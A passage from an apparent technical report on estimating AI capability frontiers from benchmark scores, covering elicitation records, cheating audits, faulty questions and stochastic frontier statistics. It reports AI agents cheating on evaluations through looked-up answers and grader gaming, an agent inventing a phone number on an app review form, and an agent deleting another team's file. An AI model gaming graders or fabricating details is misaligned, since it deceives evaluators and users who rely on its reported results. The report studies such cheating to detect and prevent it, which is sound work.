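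Analysts log every setting and every attempt, including the set-ups that didn't work. The AI Security Institute asks its researchers to report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat them. Negative results also matter for frontier estimates, because the best of three hundred scores reflects more luck than the best of three, and an analyst who sees only the top score can't tell how many attempts produced it.

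OpenAI's FrontierMath scores for o3-mini show why scores should be reported with their test settings. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses the model's announcement, which gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test of the model at high reasoning effort gave 11%. Nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the higher score came from more computation, tools, a scaffold, a vote among many answers or some mixture of these. The higher score might have been a good estimate of the model's frontier under a large budget, but outsiders could not tell what that budget was.

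A log also needs more detail than the headline limit. The prompt in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* allows a model one million tokens, counting both input and output, but once the model reaches 660,000, the software forces it to submit an answer in its next message. A log that listed only "1 million tokens" would overstate the number of tokens available for work by about half.

Evaluators then have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. Some failures may come from broken tools or misunderstood instructions, which evaluators can fix, and some successes may not be real. Checking only failures or only successes biases the estimate. For example, if evaluators rerun every suspicious failure but accept every success, their corrections can only raise the score. It is safer to decide in advance which faults justify a rerun and to apply that rule to failures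 and successes alike.

Finally, elicitation needs a stopping rule, since there is always another prompt to try. The rule might be to stop when three successive improvements to the scaffold have each added less than a point on the development tasks, or when the staff hours run out. The evaluator should write the rule down at the start and later record which condition ended the work. If the hours ran out while scores were still climbing, anyone using the result should treat it as a lower bound on what the model could reach with more effort.

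### When people help the agent

Some obstacles have nothing to do with the ability under test. An agent that can build a working website may still get stuck on a CAPTCHA. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, nobody has time to step in, so the task counts as a failure.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may clear incidental obstacles for the agent, and they judge the result by studying the logs closely instead of averaging scores. In their first experiment, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant writing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded with one human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials.

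Kapoor and colleagues call that intervention avoidable. But keeping track of credentials through a long project is arguably part of the ability being measured, unlike passing a test designed to keep machines out. They acknowledge that human help can make it unclear what the agent did and what people did, and they recommend documenting every intervention. An evaluator can then report both how far the agent got alone and what it achieved with help. If the elicitation budget includes human effort, both scores are valid, each for a different budget.

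The experiment cost about $1,000, of which 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Developing the app took only $25 in tokens. A slightly better set-up would check less often, so $1,000 overstates the price of this ability by a factor of up to forty. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend dry runs and real-time monitoring, which might catch such waste early.

Reading the logs revealed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which a simple pass mark would have hidden. The agent's success is evidence that an agent can get an app published, but not that it can do so honestly.

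Such tests supply very few data points. Variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents, so these tests are poor at ranking models. A repeat a year later may not be comparable, because the internet will contain more help. For estimating a frontier, they are mainly useful as a check on benchmarks. If agents regularly complete month-long projects while benchmark-based estimates put the frontier at a few hours, the estimates are wrong.

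### Scores that are too high

Better elicitation can also produce scores that are too high, and these distort a frontier estimate far more than an average. Suppose an analyst has 100 scores, and one of them is 80% instead of 60% because the model found the answers online, which makes it the highest. This raises the average by 0.2 points but may raise the highest score by as much as 20. A high quantile also depends on the few best scores, and a one-sided error model would tend to treat the false score as the result of unusually good testing.

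Techniques that reveal what a model can do, such as allowing a larger budget, can also give it more opportunities to cheat. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing by cheating, ten attempts would give about a 40% chance that at least one passed that way.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its own past tests for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implements it. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended work. The definition concerns the validity of the score, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

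An AI tool searched the logs, and people checked the cases it found. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, 0.3% of logs contained a success that came from looking up answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of past faults in real software, the figures were 0.1% for looked-up answers and 0.2% for grader gaming. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known security flaws, 4.8% of logs contained a success that came from grader gaming. These figures are minimums because the tool may have missed some cases.

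Successful cheating was concentrated in certain models and tasks. CAISI found grader gaming on five of the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which raised that model's score by about one point. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3, two of the more capable models in the set, cheated successfully by looking up answers. Attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, but none of the guesses worked.

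These logs date from 2025, and newer results are much worse. The security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every transcript individually (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% once passes that involved cheating were removed. The difference is about 15% of all runs, roughly fifty times the share that CAISI found on Cybench. The comparison can't show how much cheating has grown, because the models, tasks and review methods all differed, but it does show that a low rate in one audit is no reason to skip the next.

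On the logit scale, the difference between 41.5% and 26.1% is 0.7, more than the average shortfall in the earlier worked example. That much cheating could hide the whole effect of poor elicitation. But 26.1% may underestimate what the models can do, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. For estimating a frontier, closing the loophole and rerunning the task is better than marking the run as a failure.

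Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, offers a wider comparison of models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

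An analyst can't subtract these percentages from scores on other benchmarks, because Gray Swan also counts behaviour that crosses a boundary without inflating any score, such as an agent freeing disk space by deleting a file that another team was using. But the percentages differ so much between models that applying the same discount for cheating to all of them would be unfair to some and far too lenient on others. If one model solves 50% of tasks honestly, and a rival solves 40% honestly and cheats on another 15%, a leaderboard without an audit will rank the rival higher.

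### Screening for cheating and leaked questions

Telling models not to cheat helps only in part. In the Dreadnode tests, increasingly strict instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* combines clear rules, changes to the tests, and enforcement. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites. Evaluators can also remove files that give away the solution, stop agents from editing anything used in scoring, and add hidden checks. They can then automatically fail any run that breaks the rules.

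Restrictions that are too tight cause the opposite error. In an earlier prompt, CAISI told agents not to look up additional details about a vulnerability. It later stated explicitly that agents may download and read the target software's source code, since human researchers often would. Cutting off internet access can also remove documentation that a real user would have. The rules should match the situation the test is meant to represent, and they belong in the elicitation budget along with the tools.

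Reading every transcript by hand takes too long, and spot checks miss rare events. CAISI used several AI reviewers. It began with ones that flagged too much, such as any internet search, and then had people remove the false alarms. The reviewers became more reliable when they were given the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. Disagreements among the reviewers showed where the written rules were unclear.

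Keeping the transcripts also lets evaluators correct scores later. After users found that SWE-bench Verified gave agents access to information about future fixes, they could use published logs to assess the effect on the leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run the benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had run it with access.

None of this detects questions that leaked into a model's training data, because the model can then answer them without doing anything suspicious. The best protection is to use questions that no developer has seen, or to compare results on old questions with results on new ones of similar difficulty. A statistical version of this check uses regression to look for models that do better on a benchmark than their other results predict. Private questions help only if nobody who trains a model has access to them. Epoch AI states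 that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Even when no question has leaked, a model may have practised thousands of similar exercises, because, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. The model's score is then a fair measure of how well it does such exercises, but may overstate how well it would do the messier work they represent.

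### Faulty questions

Errors in the questions may raise scores when the answer key accepts a wrong answer, and they lower scores when it rejects the right one. On FrontierMath, the errors mostly lowered scores.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The count rose after human review, and the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) and 12 in the research-level Tier 4, and removed another 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities. Part of that increase presumably came from repairing the questions, since no model, however good, could have done well on the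 old version.

Many older models have a score only on the original version. To use these in its capability index, Epoch AI rescales them so that the highest possible score becomes 100%, assuming an error rate of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4. The calculation is

corrected score = raw score / (1 − error rate)

A raw score of 40% on Tiers 1 to 3 becomes 40 / 0.57, or about 70%. When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the score from the new version.

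The rescaling assumes that models got none of the faulty problems right, and that the sound problems were about as hard as the faulty ones would have been without their faults. The result also depends heavily on the error rate. With the rate of one third from the May notice, the same raw score would have become 60% instead of 70%. If an audit wrongly marks sound problems as faulty, the correction will push scores above what the models can do, and the highest scores will move by the most points. Rerunning the models on corrected problems avoids this, if the models are still available.

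Epoch AI also adjusts multiple-choice scores for guessing, so that a model that picks at random gets zero. With four options, random guessing gives 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%. Both corrections change the distances between scores, so an analyst who mixes raw and corrected scores may mistake a change of scale for a change in ability. Records should include both the raw and the corrected score for each result.

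### What each record needs

Most published results lack some of the information needed for a frontier estimate. The table lists the fields that would let a later analyst decide whether to include a score in the estimate and which budget to assign it to.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, release date and any fine-tuning, with the amount of data and computation | Two releases with similar names can have different frontiers |
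| Benchmark | Version, subset of questions and whether they are public | Scores from before and after a correction are not comparable |
| Test date and tester | When the test took place, who ran it and any financial interest in the result | Online information changes, and developers have reasons to prefer high scores |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, money, time and turns, including any point at which the software forces an answer | The frontier is defined only for a stated budget |
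| Actual use | Tokens and money spent, with waiting and other overheads listed separately | A run may end long before its limit or waste most of its money |
| Set-up | Prompt, scaffold, reasoning effort, tools and internet access | Other people need it to repeat the test or improve on it |
| Attempts and feedback | Number of attempts, what the model learned after each one and which answer counted | A success in any of ten attempts differs from a success in the first |
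| Tuning | Development tasks, set-ups tried and their scores, including failures | The best of many results is partly luck |
| Stopping | The rule chosen in advance and what actually ended the work | A score that was still rising is only a minimum |
| Human help | Each intervention, its reason and how far the agent had got without it | Help can hide a failure of the ability under test |
| Transcript review | Method, share of runs covered, cheating found and reruns made | An inflated score can set the whole estimate |
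| Score | Raw and corrected values, the formula used, number of questions and result of every run | Analysts need to separate noise from shortfall and undo corrections that prove wrong |

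## Taking the best achieved score as the frontier

The simplest estimate of the frontier is the highest valid score. For a single model, that means its best result under any set-up within the budget. For the field, it means the running maximum, which is the highest score recorded up to each date. If successive models score 40%, 55%, 50% and 61%, the running maximum is 40%, 55%, 55% and 61%. Companies often report their own models' best scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, gives scores that are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best across the model's reasoning-effort settings. Epoch AI also uses a best-score rule in its capability index.

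*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a trend curve to the running maximum for five benchmarks, using data on models from 2019 to 2025. It tries a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve, which is also S-shaped but is steepest about 37% of the way up and then approaches its ceiling slowly. It chooses between them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

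A logistic curve fitted best on GPQA Diamond, with a ceiling of 92%. By September 2026, all six models in OpenAI's comparison had passed that ceiling, with Astra at 96.0%. On HumanEval, a coding test, a Gompertz curve fitted best, with a ceiling of 104%, which no model can reach. Krakauer reads this as a sign that scores had not yet levelled off. He was mainly studying how benchmarks correlate, and he warns that his samples are small. He fitted four-parameter S-curves to running maxima with only seven to ten points each. Working in logits rules out ceilings above 100%, but seven points are still too few to show where progress will stop.

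### Why the best score is attractive

One valid success shows that a task can be done. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Carlini spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The result could compile the Linux kernel. If a hundred other teams had spent $50 each and failed, the agents would still have built that compiler, and an average over all the attempts would understate what they could do.

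Most known errors, such as token caps, missing tools and broken answer keys, also push scores down. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4 in January 2026, its software kept timing out, so a person ran the questions by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 31%, against a previous record of 19%. Averaging in the timed-out runs would have understated the model's mathematical ability because of a connection fault.

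Decisions about safety thresholds concern a system's best-case performance. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that best-case results give governments and companies time to prepare, because what an agent can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be something many agents do routinely.

The method is also easy to audit, since a sceptic can ask for one transcript and check it. It requires no assumptions about how shortfalls are distributed, and careless tests can't lower the estimate, however many there are.

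One success proves that a model can do a single task, but a benchmark score is a percentage across many tasks. A run that solves 69 of 100 questions proves that the model can solve each of those 69, but not that its expected score is 69%, because on the next run it might fail ten of them and solve only three that it missed before. Attainable performance is an expected score, so the highest recorded percentage can exceed it.

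### The maximum can err in either direction

The worked example shows how far the best score can be from a model's attainable accuracy, in this case 62%, or 0.5 logits. Noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, and shortfalls averaged 0.48 logits. The table gives the average result, calculated in logits and converted to a percentage.

| What affects the scores | One score | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
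|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 62% | 69% | 72% |
| Independent shortfalls only | 50% | 61% | 62% |
| Both | 50% | 64% | 68% |
| Noise, plus one weak scaffold shared by every run | 50% | 58% | 62% |

If noise is the only source of error, the best score is too high from the start and rises further with more testing. The expected excess grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of scores. This growth is slow but has no limit on the logit scale.

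If scores have independent shortfalls but no noise, more testing helps. The best of ten scores falls only about 0.07 logits short, because one of the ten groups has probably found a nearly ideal set-up, and doubling the number of groups roughly halves the remaining gap. If scores have both noise and shortfalls, the two errors happen to cancel at about six scores. An analyst can't rely on this, because the number of scores at which they cancel depends on the sizes of the noise and the shortfalls, which are unknown.

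The shared scaffold is the worst case for the method. Without noise, all ten runs, including the best, would fall short by the same amount, on average 0.48 logits. Noise lifts the best of 50 back to 62%, but only because a very lucky run offsets the large shortfall from the scaffold. Runs often share a weakness because evaluators like to test every system with the same software. Many more runs of GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's standard software would be unlikely to produce the 99.9% it reached with the alternative.

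Taking the maximum also favors whichever model people have tested most. With both kinds of error, a model tested once has an average best score of 50%, while an identical model tested fifty times has an average best score of 68%. A leaderboard of best scores would therefore show an 18-point gap between two identical models.

Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could test many variants there privately and publish only the highest-rated one. In simulations, the expected top rating rose with the number of variants. Some of that rise can be real, since the variants may differ in quality, and some can come from luck in the ratings, but a rival that submits a single model gets neither advantage.

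### How much luck there is on real leaderboards

Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 14 benchmarks. The paper treats a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a larger pool, so an entry can reach the top partly because the sample happens to suit it.

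To estimate the effect, they draw thousands of random subsets of the tasks and rank all the entries again on each one. They record how far each winner's score on the subset exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. Luck affects scores more on a smaller set, so they multiply the average excess by √(m/N), where m is the number of tasks in each subset and N is the number in the benchmark, to get the estimated inflation.

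On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the correction lowers this to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times in 2025. A chart of records would show every rise as progress, although seven were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has 50. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. These estimates are mostly smaller than the excess in the worked example, partly because the benchmarks are larger and partly because all entries attempt the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises the other entries' scores as well as the leader's.

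The correction accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for luck in a particular run or for shortfalls. The 78.3% is an estimate of how well a leading entry would do on similar tasks with its existing scaffold. If that scaffold lowers the model's score by five points, subtracting 0.9 describes the entry more accurately but moves the estimate further from the model's frontier.

### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

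When there is no separate development set, a simpler remedy is to choose the best set-up on one half of the questions and report its score on the other half. Rerunning the winning set-up on the same questions is easier, but it corrects only for luck in the first run, because a prompt that happens to suit those questions will suit them again.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested such remedies on mathematics and law questions, with eleven models and two methods of searching for prompts. When the best prompt was scored on the same questions used to choose it, its score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, averaged for each combination of subject and search method. But that reference comes from a rule that weights the candidate prompts almost equally, giving a prompt that scores ten points higher only about 10% more weight. Part of the difference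 is therefore the real benefit of using the best prompt, which a frontier estimate should keep.

For a frontier estimate, a better baseline for the best score is to choose one winner on half the questions, score it on the other half, and average the results over ten random splits. Against this baseline, the best score was 0.7 to 0.9 points too high in all four combinations. A single split was less reliable because the result depended on which questions landed in which half.

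The inflation can be much larger when the search is long and the questions are few. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) covers systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep those that raise their score. After 19 rounds, the gain on the questions used for selection exceeded the gain on fresh questions by 10.8 points with the smallest question set and 1.8 points with the largest.

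Properly remeasuring the set-up with the best score usually gives a slightly low estimate of the frontier. In the worked example with both kinds of error, the true figure is 62%. The best of ten scores averages 64%, but remeasuring the set-up that produced it gives an average of about 59%, because a set-up can win through luck while still having a shortfall. The remeasured figure is still the safer one to publish as demonstrated performance.

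Comparisons between models need equal numbers of attempts as well. If one model has 50 scores and another has five, the analyst can repeatedly draw five of the 50 at random, take the best each time, and compare the average of those results with the best of the other model's five. This works only if the log records every attempt. The variety of set-ups also matters, since fifty runs of one scaffold explore much less than ten runs of ten scaffolds. A high quantile depends less on any single score than the maximum does, but it doesn't correct for a weakness that all the runs share.

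### *The Capability Frontier* and its 82%

Models have different strengths, so a group of them can answer more questions than its best member. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and imagined a router that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. The frontier is the highest success probability any model has on each question, averaged over all questions.

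The best single model's score underestimates this frontier, but picking the model with the most successes on each question overestimates it. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering some question correctly, so routing between them gains nothing. After ten runs each, the luckiest model will on average have succeeded about 79% of the time, and a naive calculation would use that figure instead of 50%.

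The inflation shrinks as the number of runs grows, so Fowler and colleagues corrected for it by fitting a curve to the apparent frontier at different numbers of runs and estimating where the curve would level off with unlimited runs. They checked the result against a second statistical model, which infers each question's difficulty and topic and each AI model's ability in that topic.

In their simulations, the simplest version of the curve needed about 50 runs to fit well. With only ten runs, they had to use a more flexible version, which they acknowledge adds uncertainty. The correction lowered the estimate only slightly on average, from 89.4% to 88.8%, but on BigCodeBench, a programming test, the estimate fell from 53.6% to 49.1%.

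They then considered a more generous arrangement in which every model answers every question and a perfect, free judge picks a correct answer if there is one.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Average cut in error rate | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | – | $0.17 |
| Best model chosen for each question in advance | 88.8% | 54% | $0.08 |
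| Perfect judge, one attempt per model | 91.7% | 66% | $0.93 |
| Perfect judge, ten attempts per model | 95.2% | 82% | $9.34 |

The subtitle of the work, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is easy to misread because the 82% is an average of 16 relative reductions in error rate. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 95.2%, so the ordinary scores had already captured most of it. The 82% also gives easy benchmarks as much weight as hard ones. For example, a rise from 97.4% to 100% on the Python version of HumanEval counts as a 100% reduction. Averaging the error rates first gives a fall from 17.6% to 4.8%, which is a 73% reduction.

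Fowler and colleagues also describe their comparisons as matched in cost. That holds on average for the router, which is cheaper than the best single model because it sends many questions to cheap models. But the arrangement behind the 82% costs about 55 times as much as the best single model.

### Who picks the right answer?

Nobody has a perfect router or judge, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. On some benchmarks, the score comes almost entirely from the judge's ability to pick out the correct answer. With one attempt per model, Fowler and colleagues report 100% on GPQA Diamond, where each question normally has four options. If 21 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, so a perfect score there is no evidence of how well any model understands science.

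Other tasks do have a judge. A computer can run software tests or check a formal proof, and someone attacking a computer system finds out whether the attack worked. Eleven of the 16 benchmarks consist of programming or command-line tasks, so the objection is weaker for them than for the science questions. But the study's judge had the benchmark's own verdict, while a programmer has only the tests they thought to write. An attacker's failed attempts may also alert the defenders, even if those attempts use few tokens.

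Even a good judge of answers limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, and the judge is a set of tests that passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of every 1,000 attempts, about 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones pass. A user who accepts the first answer that passes will be right only 68% of the time, no matter how many attempts are allowed. If the tests passed only 1% of wrong answers, the user would be right 91% of the time.

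The 95.2% is therefore a frontier only if the budget includes an excellent judge. For questions without such a judge, the router's 88.8% is closer to what can be achieved, but even that assumes perfect knowledge of which model to ask.

### Solved once or solved reliably

Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

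pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

while the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p at 30% and ten attempts, the first is 97% and the second is about 0.0006%. Both describe the same model.

Repeated runs can also distinguish models with the same average score. One model might always solve the same half of a benchmark and never the rest, while another has an even chance of solving each question. Both average 50%, but with ten attempts per question, the first still solves only 50%, while the second solves 99.9% at least once.

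Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) used repeated runs to look for a ceiling. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 points between one run and two to 1.5 points between 16 and 32. Epoch AI estimated that the model's score would level off below 50%. GPT-5 also failed all 100 additional attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved.

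Such failures don't show whether the model can't solve a problem or just rarely does. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Epoch AI calculates that it would need 709 attempts for a 50% chance of solving the problem at least once.

Epoch AI pooled every run of every model it had tested and found that 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. It guessed that unlimited runs of those models would solve less than 70%. Fourteen of the 165 were solved only by ChatGPT Agent, the one system in the pool with web search, so the other systems' apparent limit was partly due to lacking that tool.

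Errors in the answer key probably also contributed to the plateau. By the count in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 corrections left about 57% of the original problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged, almost the same share that models had already solved. The match may be partly coincidence, since a model can sometimes reach the key's faulty answer by making the same mistake. Still, the plateau may have been largely due to faults in the test rather than the limits of the models. Epoch AI reported 87% for Claude Fable 5 on these tiers after the corrections, but the model was also newer, so the corrections may not explain the whole increase.

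On the harder Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the original 48 private problems in one run, more than the 13 (27%) that all earlier models together had solved at least once. Eleven of its 15 were among those 13, so most of its score came from doing in one run what had previously taken many runs by several models. Its four new problems raised the pooled total to 17 (35%). The total had reached 18 by the time GPT-5.4 Pro arrived, and that model also solved 18 (38%) in one run. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of the standard GPT-5.4 also solved 38% at least once. On the corrected Tier 4, OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

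On other tests, current models still score differently when given several attempts. On SRE-Bench, where models must work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same independent chance of success on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so its failures must be concentrated in tasks that it almost never solves. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so Sol solved fewer tasks in four attempts than Astra did in one.

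Which figure to use depends on how much a failure matters. An attacker who can try four times unnoticed needs only one success, so pass@4 is a fair measure of the threat. A company that wants ten tasks done in a row without supervision needs them all to succeed, and a model that succeeds at each task 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, next to any best-case result.

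## Models in which scores fall mostly below the frontier

Reporting only the best score discards information from the other scores about how much results vary by chance and how far a poor set-up can lower them. A statistical model can use every score, but it has to assume that scores fall mostly below the system's maximum. If it assumes the usual symmetric errors, it estimates the average score instead.

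### What ordinary regression estimates

Least squares, the most common form of regression, fits a line or curve to data by minimising the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the curve. It treats a point above the curve the same as one equally far below it, so the curve runs through the middle of the data. In the running example, where a model's attainable accuracy is 62% (0.5 logits) and shortfalls average 0.48 logits, least squares gives an estimate of about 50%.

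Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977) point out in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models* that least squares still gets the slopes right and only the height of the line wrong. Suppose the frontier rises by one logit a year and the average shortfall stays at 0.48 logits. The regression line then rises just as fast but sits 0.48 logits lower, so it reaches any given level almost six months late.

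This reassurance holds only if shortfalls are unrelated to release date. AISI found that a low token cap lowers the newest models' scores the most. If the average shortfall grows by 0.2 logits a year, the line rises by 0.8 logits a year instead of one, and a forecast based on it becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

### A method from economics

Economists had the same problem when estimating production functions, which give the most output a firm could get from its labour, fuel and machines. Their data came from real firms, many of them wasteful. In the 1960s, some economists tried fitting a curve that lay on or above every firm while staying as close to them as possible. Applied to a set of scores from one AI model, this method returns the best score. One freak observation can move the whole curve, just as one freak score can raise the maximum. Other economists let a fixed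 share of firms lie above the curve, but Aigner and colleagues objected that the choice of share was essentially arbitrary.

Aigner and colleagues proposed splitting the error in two instead. Meeusen and van den Broeck published the same idea independently in 1977. The method is now called stochastic frontier analysis, and its equation is

y = f(x) + v − u

This is the equation from the start of the report, except that the frontier f(x) depends on x, which is a firm's inputs or, for an AI model, a variable such as release date or training compute. A drought that ruins a farmer's crop is part of the noise v, and poor management is part of the shortfall u.

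If there are no shortfalls, this model becomes ordinary regression. If there is no noise, no score can exceed the frontier, and the best-fitting frontier for a single AI system is its highest score. Using either ordinary regression or the highest score therefore assumes that one of the two kinds of error doesn't exist.

### The shape of the combined error

Even if the frontier is known, the analyst observes only the gap between the score and the frontier, ε = v − u, and not v or u separately. The method works because the distribution of ε is lopsided.

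Let v be normal with standard deviation σᵥ, and let u be half-normal with scale σᵤ, as in the running example. A gap of ε can arise in many ways, each combining a shortfall u with noise of ε + u. The density of ε, meaning how likely gaps near that value are, comes from multiplying the two densities and adding up over every possible shortfall:

f(ε) = ∫₀^∞ (2/σᵤ) φ(u/σᵤ) × (1/σᵥ) φ((ε + u)/σᵥ) du

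The symbol φ stands for the density of the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor of 2 appears because a half-normal distribution has all its probability on one side of zero. The exponent inside the integral contains two squared terms, which completing the square rearranges as

u²/σᵤ² + (ε + u)²/σᵥ² = (u − m)²/s² + ε²/σ²

where σ² = σᵤ² + σᵥ², m = −ε σᵤ²/σ² and s = σᵤσᵥ/σ. The last term does not contain u, so it comes out of the integral. What remains is the area to the right of zero under a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s. That area is Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Writing λ for the ratio σᵤ/σᵥ gives

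f(ε) = (2/σ) φ(ε/σ) Φ(−λε/σ)

The φ part is a bell curve. The Φ part is close to 1 when ε is far below zero and close to 0 when ε is far above zero, so it shrinks the right side of the bell and leaves a long tail on the left.

This is the skew-normal distribution, which the statistician Adelchi Azzalini named and studied in 1985. *Robust inference for linear regression models with possibly skewed error distribution* (2024) uses it in place of the normal error in ordinary regression. In Azzalini's notation, the density is (2/ω) φ((x − ξ)/ω) Φ(α(x − ξ)/ω), with location ξ, scale ω and skewness parameter α. For benchmark scores in logits, ω is σ, α is −λ, and ξ is the frontier rather than the average or peak of the scores.

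Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for any symmetric distribution. For the combined error it is

skewness = −0.218σᵤ³ / (0.363σᵤ² + σᵥ²)^1.5

With σᵤ = 0.6 and σᵥ = 0.2, this is about −0.67. Without noise, it would be almost −1.

The method depends on this asymmetry because the average and spread of the scores are not enough to determine the frontier. Scores averaging 50% with a given spread could come from a 50% frontier with a lot of noise or a higher frontier with large shortfalls. We can distinguish these cases by the skewness. In the running example, the average cubed distance is −0.047. Dividing by −0.218 gives 0.216, whose cube root is 0.6, so σᵤ is 0.6. The average shortfall is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48 logits, and adding it to the average score of 0.02 logits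 recovers the frontier of 0.5.

Analysts more often use maximum likelihood, which finds the values of F, σᵤ and σᵥ that make the observed scores most probable under the density above. It usually makes better use of the data, but it still relies on the lopsided shape of the score distribution to separate shortfall from noise.

### How much of one score is shortfall

Once the analyst has estimates of the frontier and both scales, the next step is to divide the gap behind a single score into shortfall and noise. Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues (1982), in *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function*, showed how. The derivation above has already done most of the work. For a given ε, the possible shortfalls follow the normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, cut off below zero. The average of that distribution is

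E(u | ε) = m + s × φ(m/s) / Φ(m/s)

Suppose a group in the running example reports a score of 50%, or 0 logits, so ε is −0.5. Then m = 0.5 × 0.36/0.40 = 0.45 and s = 0.6 × 0.2/0.632 = 0.19. The last term adds about 0.005, so the expected shortfall is 0.455 logits. The remaining −0.045 is the expected noise. The expected shortfall accounts for nearly all of the gap because σᵤ is three times σᵥ.

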